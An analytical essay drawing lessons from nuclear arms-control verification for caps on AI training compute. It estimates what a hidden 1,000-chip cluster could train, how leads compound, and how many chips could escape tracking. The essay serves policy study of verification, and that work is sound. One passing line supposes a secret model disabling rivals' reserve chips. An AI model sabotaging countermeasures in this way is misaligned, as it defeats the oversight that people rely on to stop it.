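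By 1996, according to Fetter, inspectors were confident they had found all of Iraq's significant nuclear weapon facilities. But Iraq kept obstructing them. It had also destroyed some of its other banned weapons secretly and without proper records, so it could not prove they were gone. The United States and Britain invaded in 2003, partly because they believed Iraq had revived its weapons programmes, and found that it had not restarted its nuclear work. A strict ban with strong inspection had largely ended the nuclear violation by then, but the remaining suspicion still contributed to the war.

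### Defectors and whistleblowers

Satellite photographs of Soviet laboratories could not show whether the scientists inside were making weapons or vaccines. Pasechnik knew what they were trying to produce. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later revealed much more about the production of anthrax and other agents.

Even so, it took 17 years for someone like Pasechnik to come forward. We don't know how many people understood enough of the Soviet programme to expose it, but if there were 1,000, one defector in 17 years is one per 17,000 person-years. At that rate, a secret project with 300 people would have about an 8% chance of exposure over five years, and a cache of old weapons known to ten people would have a 0.3% chance. If one person in 1,000 came forward each year, as might happen in a more open country, the chances would be 78% for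 the project and 5% for the cache.

These figures fit Fetter's view that informants are much more useful against new production, which would take several hundred scientists and technicians, than against a few old bombs in trusted hands. He suggests that a disarmament treaty could make each country pass laws that require citizens to report violations and protect them from retaliation. Such laws would help least in the countries that others most suspected. But repression does not guarantee secrecy. Fetter points out that Iraq and North Korea both had high-level defectors, while the United States has kept some important secrets for a very long time.

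Defectors can also mislead. An Iraqi engineer with the code name Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile germ-weapon laboratories. American officials used his story to argue for war in 2003, and he later admitted that he had made it up. Kamel had told inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. That was largely true, but it did little to reassure anyone. An informant who reports a hidden weapon can tell inspectors where to look for it, but a report that no weapons exist gives them no particular place to search.

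### Missing cases and tangled causes

This record omits violations that nobody discovered. Small, well-hidden violations are the most likely to be missing, and they would matter most under a deep limit. Still, a violator that used hidden weapons to disarm or coerce a rival would have revealed them, so it is somewhat reassuring that no such case is known.

Koch and colleagues studied four violations: Germany's evasion of the Versailles limits, a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and the Iraqi and North Korean weapons programmes. They conclude that deterring a determined violator is difficult and perhaps nearly impossible. They recognise that studying only violations skews the sample, but reply that few agreements have never been violated. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a treaty that was violated once may have prevented many other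 violations.

The cases with deeper limits also differed from the others in quality of inspection, type of weapon and character of government, and four cases are far too few to separate the effects of these factors from the effect of the limit's depth. The Soviet programme, which faced no inspectors, stayed largely hidden for 17 years, while Iraq kept its last major nuclear secrets for about four years after inspectors gained wide powers. Since both countries were under a limit of zero, this difference suggests that inspection matters a great deal. But Iraq had also just lost a war, was much smaller, and was hiding the remains of a programme that inspectors had already found.

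Koch and colleagues attribute violations mainly to causes other than how low the limits are. They find that authoritarian governments cheat more and that governments are more likely to break agreements forced on them. They think the most important cause may be that violators often care more about cheating than other countries care about stopping it. Weimar Germany was a democracy, but it violated the Versailles treaty, which it never accepted as legitimate. The treaty also set very low limits, so this case doesn't show whether Germany cheated because the limits were low or because they were imposed.

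### Accounting for material made long ago

In all four cases in the table, the violator built something new. A former nuclear power under a deep limit could cheat just by keeping some of what it already had, and to rule this out, inspectors would need to work out what it had produced over decades.

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them up. It made six bombs in the 1980s, secretly began dismantling them in 1990 and admitted to them in 1993. It then gave the IAEA a history of the programme and a list of the people involved, and let inspectors interview those people and visit any relevant site.

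Inspectors easily confirmed that South Africa had dismantled the six bombs, but they had much more difficulty showing that there had never been a seventh. To do so, they needed to know how much highly enriched uranium the plant at Valindaba had produced. South Africa declared much less than the plant's design would have allowed. Officials explained that accidents had shut the plant down and that it had also made reactor fuel, and the original handwritten operating records supported this explanation. Using these records, the IAEA reached an estimate that matched the declaration to within its accepted margin of 25 kilograms.

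A direct check gave much less certainty. The uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant should equal the amount that leaves in the product, the waste and the tails (the depleted uranium left over). South Africa had about 370 tons of tails in some 600 cylinders, and the operators had kept poor records of how much uranium-235 remained in them. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the average concentration changes the calculated total of uranium-235 by 37 kilograms. That is enough for three bombs at the 12 kilograms each that Fetter assumes, although South Africa's own simple design needed far more.

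The IAEA could have measured the cylinders but decided the extra confidence was not worth the expense. Fetter thinks other countries accepted South Africa's account partly because it had little incentive to cheat. It faced no nuclear-armed enemy, and its government worried mainly about control of the bombs during the move to majority rule. Other countries would probably demand more of Russia or China.

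The United States has found the same problem in its own accounts. In 1996 its Department of Energy reported that the country had produced or acquired 111.4 tonnes of plutonium since the 1940s. Of this, 99.5 tonnes were in stock, and the department attributed another 9.1 tonnes to nuclear tests, waste, radioactive decay and other removals. That left an inventory difference of 2.8 tonnes, or 2.5% of the total. At 4 kilograms per weapon, this would be enough for 700 weapons.

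There is no evidence that anyone stole or hid this plutonium. Fetter attributes most or all of the difference to errors in measurement and record-keeping, overestimates of what reactors produced, and underestimates of what went into waste. Such gaps arise easily. For example, the department estimated losses to waste at 3.4 tonnes but the plutonium actually in the waste at 3.9 tonnes, a half-tonne difference that would be enough for 125 weapons.

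Fetter expects the American accounts for highly enriched uranium to be worse, and Russian and Chinese records to be less reliable than American ones. He doubts that anyone could reduce the uncertainty below several percent. The table expresses these errors as equivalent numbers of weapons, using his estimates of military stockpiles in the mid-1990s.

| Source of uncertainty | Weapons | Share of a ceiling of 1,000 | Share of a ceiling of 100 |
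|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa: 25 kg of uranium | 2 | 0.2% | 2% |
| Britain, France or China: 5% of military material | about 100 | 10% | 100% |
| United States: plutonium inventory difference | 700 | 70% | 700% |
| United States or Russia: 5% of military material | about 5,000 | 500% | 5,000% |

Under a ceiling of zero, a hidden stock the size of any figure in the second column could give its owner a monopoly. The American plutonium difference alone is equivalent to more than the 50 to 500 weapons that Wiesner reported as the uncertainty in 1960. But these figures are amounts that inspectors could fail to notice, not estimates of what anyone has hidden, and a violator would still have to turn the material into weapons. An honest government would also have trouble proving its innocence, since the United States, for example, could not produce the missing 2.8 tonnes.

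Inspectors have some methods that do not depend on a country's records. Neutrons slowly change the mix of isotopes in the permanent parts of a reactor, such as its graphite blocks. Inspectors can sample these parts to estimate how much energy the reactor produced in its lifetime, and so how much plutonium it made. Fetter puts the error at perhaps 10%. For a plutonium total as large as the American one, that is 11 tonnes, enough for almost 2,800 weapons, so the method could expose a very large lie but not a small cache. It would still be useful where records are authentic but wrong. Soviet plant managers, for example, may have under-reported production in good years and kept the surplus to meet their quotas in bad ones.

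### What inspectors could establish at zero

Counting warheads as well as material would help, especially if the count began early. Fetter (1998), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, a later draft of his study, notes that in 1992 the CIA put Russia's arsenal at 30,000 weapons, plus or minus 5,000. A Russian minister later said the stockpile had peaked at 45,000, which cast doubt even on that range. Fetter wants the nuclear powers to declare their warheads while they still have thousands, and favours putting an identifying tag on each one. Inspectors who had checked tens of thousands of warheads over many years would have more reason to believe a declaration of a few hundred than inspectors who arrived after the rest had gone. By the mid-1990s the United States and Russia were already dismantling large numbers of warheads without such checks.

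Fetter thinks that even with good cooperation, inspectors could not be sure that a government had declared all its warheads. They could be certain that missile silos and missile submarines were gone, and highly confident that the declared warheads no longer existed. But a government could hide a few dozen weapons, perhaps a few hundred, by falsifying records to show that it had never assembled them or by claiming that it had lost them at sea. Several would fit in a delivery truck, and a small group of technicians could look after them. Surprise inspections would help only if inspectors knew where to go, and a violator might plant false evidence to send them to the wrong place.

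Time might not help much either. If inspectors or intelligence agencies had a 5% chance each year of finding each weapon, they would probably discover a cache of ten within a few years. But Fetter argues that a well-designed cache need not produce any sign they could observe. Their annual chance could then be close to zero, and ten years without a discovery would be very weak evidence that no cache exists.

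He is more optimistic about detecting new production. Making enough material for five weapons a year would take 25 to 50 tons of uranium concentrate, and he considers a mining operation of that size detectable. Plants that separate plutonium also release radioactive gases that are hard to trap completely. A small enrichment plant would be harder to find. He would shorten the IAEA's standard for detecting stolen plutonium or highly enriched uranium from one month to a week or less, because a former nuclear power could turn the material into weapon parts within days.

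Fetter concludes that no inspection system could rule out a dozen or even a hundred hidden bombs. If H is 100, then in the earlier example of an attack on missiles in silos, M falls below H at a ceiling of about 26 if each warhead has a 50% chance of destroying its silo, and at about 100 if the chance is 90%. This assumes that the violator also has hidden missiles to carry the bombs. His estimate therefore gives good reason to worry about cheating under ceilings in the tens, and perhaps up to 100 if forces are vulnerable. It gives much less reason to worry under a ceiling of 500, or under a lower one if enough of the honest side's weapons are safely at sea.

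Fetter thinks disarmament to zero will become possible when governments believe that small-scale cheating "no longer seems very likely or very important". Cheating would matter less if each former nuclear power could keep some weapon components in storage under international monitoring. If one country removed its components, alarms would alert the others, which could then assemble their own weapons. This would also weaken the case for hiding bombs as insurance. But countries would want to keep weapons laboratories and tritium plants to support the reserve, and these could help hide a secret programme. Dispersing the components in a crisis could also start the race to rearm that Schelling feared. A hundred hidden bombs would still be decisive if they could destroy the storage sites first, so Fetter would bury the components deeply, spread them over several sites or prepare to disperse them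 quickly.

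## Calculations of what a hidden training run could yield

For AI, the counterpart of Fetter's hundred hidden bombs might be a secret cluster of 1,000 chips. This calculation assumes for now that a party can hide them. Each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP a second, but it achieves well under that in training because it is idle much of the time while data arrives from memory and other chips. At 40% utilisation, the cluster completes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in 180 days.

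The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the hidden run is about 30% as large. GPT-4.5 took ten times as much FLOP as the hidden run, and xAI's Grok 4, the largest run known to Epoch AI, took about 80 times as much. These figures are rough because developers rarely publish them. Epoch AI's method of inferring FLOP from test scores was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when it was tested on models of known size.

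Newer models make the hidden run look more useful. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4-Pro, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. According to Trilogy AI's *The Gap Closes Again*, V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its weights for each token, or fragment of text, and trained on 33 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, so V4-Pro took roughly 10^25 FLOP. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it second among open-weight reasoning models and rated DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had released only months before. V4-Flash uses 13 billion weights per token, so if it trained on as much text, it took about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of the hidden run.

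The estimate of 6 × 10^24 is probably high. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15–35% utilisation for the main part of training on similar chips. At those rates, the hidden run would be between 2.3 × 10^24 and 5.4 × 10^24.

Developers also use most of their research computing to find out what to train. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took only 10% of this spending at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. If a violator divided its hidden chips in the same way, it would have only about 10^24 FLOP left for the final run. But it could do small experiments lawfully, or copy methods that others had already tested, and save the hidden chips for the run that broke the cap. A method that worked in small experiments might still fail in the large run.

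### What extra computing buys

Researchers have found that AI models improve fairly predictably as training computing grows, a pattern described by scaling laws. Returns diminish because each equal step in performance requires multiplying the amount of computing by the same factor. If going from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP improves performance by one step, the next step requires going to 10^25 FLOP.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the score rises by 6.5 points each time training FLOP grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or 15 points for each factor of ten. If a hidden run of size H and a lawful run at the cap L use the same methods, the hidden run's expected lead is therefore 6.5 × ln(H/L) points. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports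 that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and we can use this rate to convert the lead into months.

| Cap (FLOP) | Hidden run relative to the cap | Lead in ECI points | At the recent pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 0.6% | −33 | 28 months behind |
| 10^26 | 6% | −18 | 15 months behind |
| 10^25 | 62% | −3 | 3 months behind |
| 10^24 | 6 times | +12 | 10 months ahead |
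| 10^23 | 62 times | +27 | 23 months ahead |

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues put Claude Opus 4.8, a model from 2026, 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Under a cap of 10^24, the violator would lead its rivals by about three-quarters of that difference. That is a large advantage for a programmer, but not obviously enough to disarm or coerce a country.

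The table supports part of the claim about deep limits, since the hidden run gives a lead only when the cap is below its own size. But the lead grows by the same 15 points with each tenfold cut, and the table shows no point at which it becomes decisive. If a 15-point lead were decisive, the hidden run would be decisive under any cap below about 6 × 10^23, and if it took 30 points, the cap would have to be below 6 × 10^22. Nobody knows how many points would be decisive, or whether any lead on this index would be. For missiles in silos, we could count how many of the survivors a hundred hidden missiles would destroy.

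The positive leads also assume that the other parties have only models trained under the cap. If a cap of 10^24 FLOP took effect in 2026, everyone could keep using V4-Pro, which took more compute to train than the hidden run. A secret model trained from scratch with the same methods would give the violator no lead. The violator would do better to use its hidden FLOP to improve an existing model, or to wait for better methods.

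### Better methods and effective compute

Training methods and data keep improving. Once they are ten times as efficient as in GPT-4's day, the hidden run will be equivalent to one of 6 × 10^25 FLOP using the methods and data of that time, or about three times GPT-4's training compute. A fixed cap on FLOP therefore permits more capable models every year, and a fixed number of hidden chips can also produce them.

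Estimates of the rate of improvement vary widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts it at around 1.6 times a year when the amount of data and model size stay the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guesses about 10 times, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The highest figures are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It finds 16 to 60 times, depending on how one averages the data, and expects about 20 times in the following year.

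Few models have published FLOP figures, so a single pair of models can distort a trend. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the computing. A fivefold gain every month would improve efficiency by a factor of 244 million in a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and other researchers compared individual models directly and found that efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 400 a year. They called this method quite unreliable.

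The rate determines how soon lawful developers could match the hidden model without breaking the cap. Under a cap of 10^24, they need methods about 6.2 times as efficient as the violator's.

| Annual gain in efficiency | Time to match the hidden model under a cap of 10^24 |
|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 47 months |
| 3 times | 20 months |
| 10 times | 10 months |
| 20 times | 7 months |
| 60 times | 5 months |

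The lower rates are probably better guides here. MIRI measured how cheaply later developers could reach a level that someone else had already reached, which they can do partly by learning from the stronger model's answers. Rivals would not have access to a secret model's answers. The violator could also use the new methods in another hidden run and so keep its lead until someone stopped it.

A low cap might slow the lawful developers' progress as well. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with old and new methods to see where the gains came from. In experiments that Ho describes, the modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times, though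 this figure deserves some caution because it lies about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments. But if many good methods pay off only in large runs, a violator that exceeds the cap gets more benefit from each method as well as the extra FLOP.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, meant only to show what might happen, in which developers already have better algorithms than they have the computing power to use. Effective compute then grows with the square of training FLOP. A sixfold advantage in FLOP becomes a 39-fold advantage in effective compute, and the lead under a cap of 10^24 FLOP doubles from 12 points to 24.

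### Why training FLOP is an unreliable guide to ability

Grok 4 suggests that training FLOP is an unreliable guide to a model's ability. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model but did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Three techniques have weakened the connection between training FLOP and ability.

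Reinforcement learning lets a model attempt tasks and adjusts it according to whether it succeeds. According to figures Ho collected, early models that learned to reason this way needed roughly a tenth of the training compute to reach the same scores on some science and mathematics tests. But reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, because the model has to generate many attempts. At the 5–20% utilisation that Denain and Wu assume, the hidden cluster would complete only 0.8 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 180 days. Those FLOP might still add more ability than a larger number used to train a model from scratch, especially if the violator began with a good lawful model.

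Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that developers could distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, with about 4 billion tokens. Training a model with 32 billion weights on that many tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1% of a cap of 10^23. A distilled model of that size scored 94% on a mathematics test and 62% on a harder science test, compared with 97% and 72% for R1. Narrow tests like these can make distillation look better than it is. The article tentatively concludes that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation reduces the computing needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

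Distillation would help a violator most under a high cap, when stronger lawful models are available to learn from. Under a low cap, a hidden model might already be the strongest in existence, and distillation would then mainly let its owner make a smaller, cheaper-to-run version.

A developer can also get better answers from an unchanged model by letting it work for longer or try many times. Cunningham and colleagues use older studies to estimate how much of this extra computing would match a given gain in ability. By their estimate, the 12-point lead under a cap of 10^24 is equivalent to using 6 to 35 times more computing to run the model. If the agreement let lawful parties keep large data centres for running models, they could make up for the lead on many tasks. However, the estimate combines two studies with different tasks and models, and a weaker model would surely never solve some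 problems however often it tried.

### A large workforce on a small cluster

A hidden run would be decisive only if it produced a better model, the model did a great deal of valuable work, and that work gave the model's owner power before others could respond. Researchers can calculate the size of a run and have measured how size affects test scores, though with wide margins of error. The evidence that AI speeds up research comes mostly from developers' reports about themselves. The last step, from faster research to power over other countries, is almost entirely conjecture.

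Unlike a trained scientist, a trained model can be copied, so once the run is over the owner can load it onto every chip it has. Running a model takes about two operations per active weight for each token. If the hidden model is about as large as V4-Pro and the 1,000 chips run it at 10% utilisation, together they produce about a million tokens a second. That is enough for 20,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each, though memory limits on the chips could reduce the number considerably.

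Twenty thousand copies of a model working around the clock would be valuable to a secret programme. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that such copies will soon expand the effective workforce of each leading American developer from thousands of people to tens and then hundreds of thousands. But rivals can copy their models too. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, which are about as fast as the chips in this example. It could run about 30 million copies of a lawful model of the same size, 1,500 times as many as the violator could run. Offsetting a 12-point lead would take only 6 to 35 times as many.

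The advantage from copying a model depends heavily on whether the agreement limits running models as well as training them. If it caps only training runs, a violator with 1,000 hidden chips has a better model but only a tiny share of the world's AI labour. If it also removes most of the chips, 20,000 copies of a better model could be a much larger share.

### Whether AI could multiply the lead

The most serious argument that a small run could be decisive is that its owner might use the model to improve AI. Better algorithms would make the next model more capable without any new chips, and that model could find still better algorithms. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if progress in software alone can accelerate in this way, limits on hardware would not prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. In that case, the 1,000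 chips would only need to produce a model capable enough to start the process.

Cunningham and colleagues express the strength of this feedback as a product of three numbers. The first is the return to research, which they put at about 1 because efficiency and research effort both seem to have grown about threefold a year. The second is the number of ECI points added by each e-fold gain in efficiency, which is 6.5, the same as for an e-fold gain in training FLOP. The third is how much each extra point raises research productivity. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1, which requires each point to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

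They estimate that each extra point in a model's score currently raises research productivity by 9% or less. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, when the best models scored about 16 points more than in early 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. If researchers find a 10% improvement in efficiency, the better model raises research productivity by about 5.5%, which in time yields another 5.5% gain in efficiency, followed by about 3%, and so on. The gains level off at a total of about 24%.

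Feedback of this strength would still matter to a violator. If it had as many researchers and as much computing for experiments as its rivals, and the 9% figure held, its 12-point lead under a cap of 10^24 would eventually grow to about 27 points. These assumptions favour the violator, because a secret project would have far fewer researchers and far less computing. Renting 1,000 chips for 180 days would cost about $6–13 million at the prices Denain and Wu use, while OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research computing in 2024.

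The 15% threshold is uncertain. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, rather than threefold, the return to research is about 2 and the threshold falls to 7%, which is below the estimated 9%. On the other hand, the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues say. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold lately. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. But the 9% is an average over a period when the models were getting more useful, so the latest value may be higher.

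Ho thinks an explosive acceleration is less likely than he used to, mainly because much past progress came from applying a few good ideas in ever larger runs. He still gives about a 15% chance to gains of five orders of magnitude in a year once AI can automate AI research. Gains that fast could make a hidden run decisive, but only if the run produced a model that could do most of the research by itself. Nothing in the scaling figures suggests that a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP would produce such a model when the much larger runs of 2025 did not. That outcome becomes more plausible after several more years of better methods.

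### What developers have measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) is the best-known developer account of how work at AI companies has changed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it reports that the lines of code each engineer added per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It also compares human researchers' choices about how to proceed with AI research with Claude's. Claude Mythos Preview chose better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company introduced its coding tool.

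The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to the code for OpenAI's Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier.

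These figures leave little doubt that AI has become a routine part of AI research, but they show much less about how quickly the research is advancing. Eight times as many lines of code need not contain eight times as many useful ideas, and spending on agents doesn't measure progress. In a broader 2026 survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, technical workers guessed that their own productivity had risen 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain that people at Anthropic guessed for themselves.

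METR has also tried a more direct test. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Participants have achieved a 33-fold speed-up through 82 improvements, and METR estimated that each further 1% takes a person about 16 hours. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions. Most of the human effort had gone into ideas that did not work, which suggests why running experiments can matter more than writing code.

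Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that picks only the apples it can reach, so it may strip the lower branches very fast and then stop. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI eliminates all the computing that process needs, overall efficiency only doubles, which is worth about 4.5 ECI points.

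The need for experiments may be the hardest limit for a violator to get around. If each new idea needs a test on many chips, 20,000 copies of a brilliant model could spend most of their time waiting for the same 1,000 chips that they need to run on. Studies of how far extra labour can substitute for experimental computing have been inconclusive. Forecasters also disagree. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

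### From ability to power

A better model gives its owner power only when it changes something outside the computer. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may accelerate first in narrow tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, with much slower progress elsewhere. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Governments may move faster than firms when they see a military advantage, but new weapons still need factories, tests and trained crews. Attacks on computer networks need much less, so they are probably the quickest way to gain power from a secret model.

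Secrecy slows this process further. A violator cannot sell access to the model or use it throughout its economy without making people wonder where it came from. Like a state with a hidden bomb, it can either use the model quietly for limited purposes or use it openly, in which case its rivals will start to respond.

Rivals have often caught up quickly with AI leaders. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. In these cases the followers knew what the leader had achieved and could often study its product. They would have neither advantage while a model stayed secret.

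Other parties could match a small hidden run fairly easily once they discovered it. If the agreement had capped training runs but left chips in place, and they decided to exceed the cap in response, they could repeat the violator's 180 days of computing in 18 days with 10,000 chips. The largest data centre could in principle do it in about three hours. Preparing the data and methods would take longer than the computing. If the agreement had removed nearly all the chips, the other parties would first have to make or assemble new ones, while the violator could go on training. Epoch AI estimates that a very large data centre takes about two years to build, but matching 1,000 hidden chips would not require one that large. A few thousand chips in reserve could therefore shorten the violator's lead considerably, unless its model had already found a way to disable them.

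## Estimates of how much computing power could be hidden

The 1,000 hidden chips in the last calculation were an assumption. The number a party could hide depends on how many chips exist, how well others can account for them, and how small a site must be for inspectors to have little chance of finding it.

### The world's stock of AI chips

The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts also count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform as many operations per second. The total happens to be close to 20 million on this measure too.

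Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the number of chips mainly from designers' revenue and estimated prices, and fills gaps with company statements, analysts' figures and press reports. Most of its 90% intervals run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. The figures for Nvidia are the most reliable, because Nvidia has disclosed some of its shipments, and those for Amazon are the least reliable. The count leaves out smaller designers and does not subtract worn-out chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, but this figure probably comes from the same data, so it does little to confirm Epoch's estimate.

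In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error that had counted some of Oracle's chips twice and inflated the total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Although no one had hidden any chips, an error of this size by specialists shows that public data cannot support an agreement that depends on finding the last few thousand.

The stock is also growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025, and its *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6 times over a more recent year. At that rate, the stock would pass 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. A 1% gap would grow with the stock, which is a reason to start counting early, as Fetter advised for warheads.

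Production is far more concentrated than ownership. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips. Three companies make most of the fast memory those chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The main exception is Huawei, which has a separate supply chain in China and accounted for about 6% of the chips sold in 2025. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the capacity delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

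*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of how verification weakens as the permitted amount of computing falls. It concludes that governments could track each new chip from the factory onwards while production stays as concentrated as it is now. If necessary, they could halt production. A hidden stock would then have to come mostly from chips already in circulation when tracking began.

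Hidden chips would not last as long as hidden plutonium. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years, though experts disagree. The danger would therefore be greatest in the first few years, and inspectors who controlled new production for a decade could probably stop worrying about most of the chips they had missed at the start.

### Smuggled chips

The best evidence on how many chips can drop out of the records comes from smuggling into China. American export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips there since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China had received 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world stock and roughly a third of the AI computing capacity in China.

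Epoch AI combines two estimates of the number of chips diverted to China. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up for undiscovered cases, which gave about 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gives about 700,000.

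Neither method is very reliable. Two alleged cases make up almost nine-tenths of the H100-equivalents in the first estimate's list, so that estimate would change a lot if either allegation proved wrong. To correct for undiscovered cases, Epoch AI assumed that about 25% of diverted chips had been discovered, with a range from 10% to 80%. It chose these figures partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

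Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. If the sellers were telling the truth, the listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS's estimate for the whole of 2024 was about 140,000 chips, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended this estimate to 2025 and got a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it appears.

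Customs data provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. In the largest alleged diversion, $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000. Because the gap covers only one route, it is consistent with a total of several hundred thousand, but it can't show whether the total is closer to 300,000 or a million.

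Smuggling figures show how many chips can leave their sellers' records, not how many a government could run together in secret. Buying and selling these chips is legal inside China, and dealers advertise them openly. One told reporters that customers ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Chips spread among hundreds of companies would have to be collected to form a hidden cluster, which a determined government might be able to do. China also has little reason to help enforce the current controls, but an AI agreement would make it a party to them. The smuggling figures therefore probably overstate what a violator could hide under a well-run agreement. They are a better guide to what might happen if a party did not really want to enforce it.

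### What a gap of 1% would allow

If inspectors could locate 99% of the 20 million chips, the missing 1% would be 200,000 chips. That is about twice OpenAI's entire computing capacity at the end of 2023, as estimated in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Under the assumptions used for the 1,000-chip cluster (10^15 FLOP a second from each chip, 40% utilisation and 180 days), the missing chips could perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, two and a half times as much as training Grok 4 took.

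The assumed speed per chip is about half of an H100's theoretical peak in 8-bit arithmetic, 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP a second according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The assumed utilisation is rather high. These two errors roughly cancel out for a developer that can train in 8-bit arithmetic.

The same assumptions give the number of missing chips that would be enough to match each cap on training.

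| Cap (FLOP) | Missing chips that could match it in 180 days | Share of a stock of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 160,000 | 0.8% |
| 10^26 | 16,000 | 0.08% |
| 10^25 | 1,600 | 0.008% |
| 10^24 | 160 | 0.0008% |

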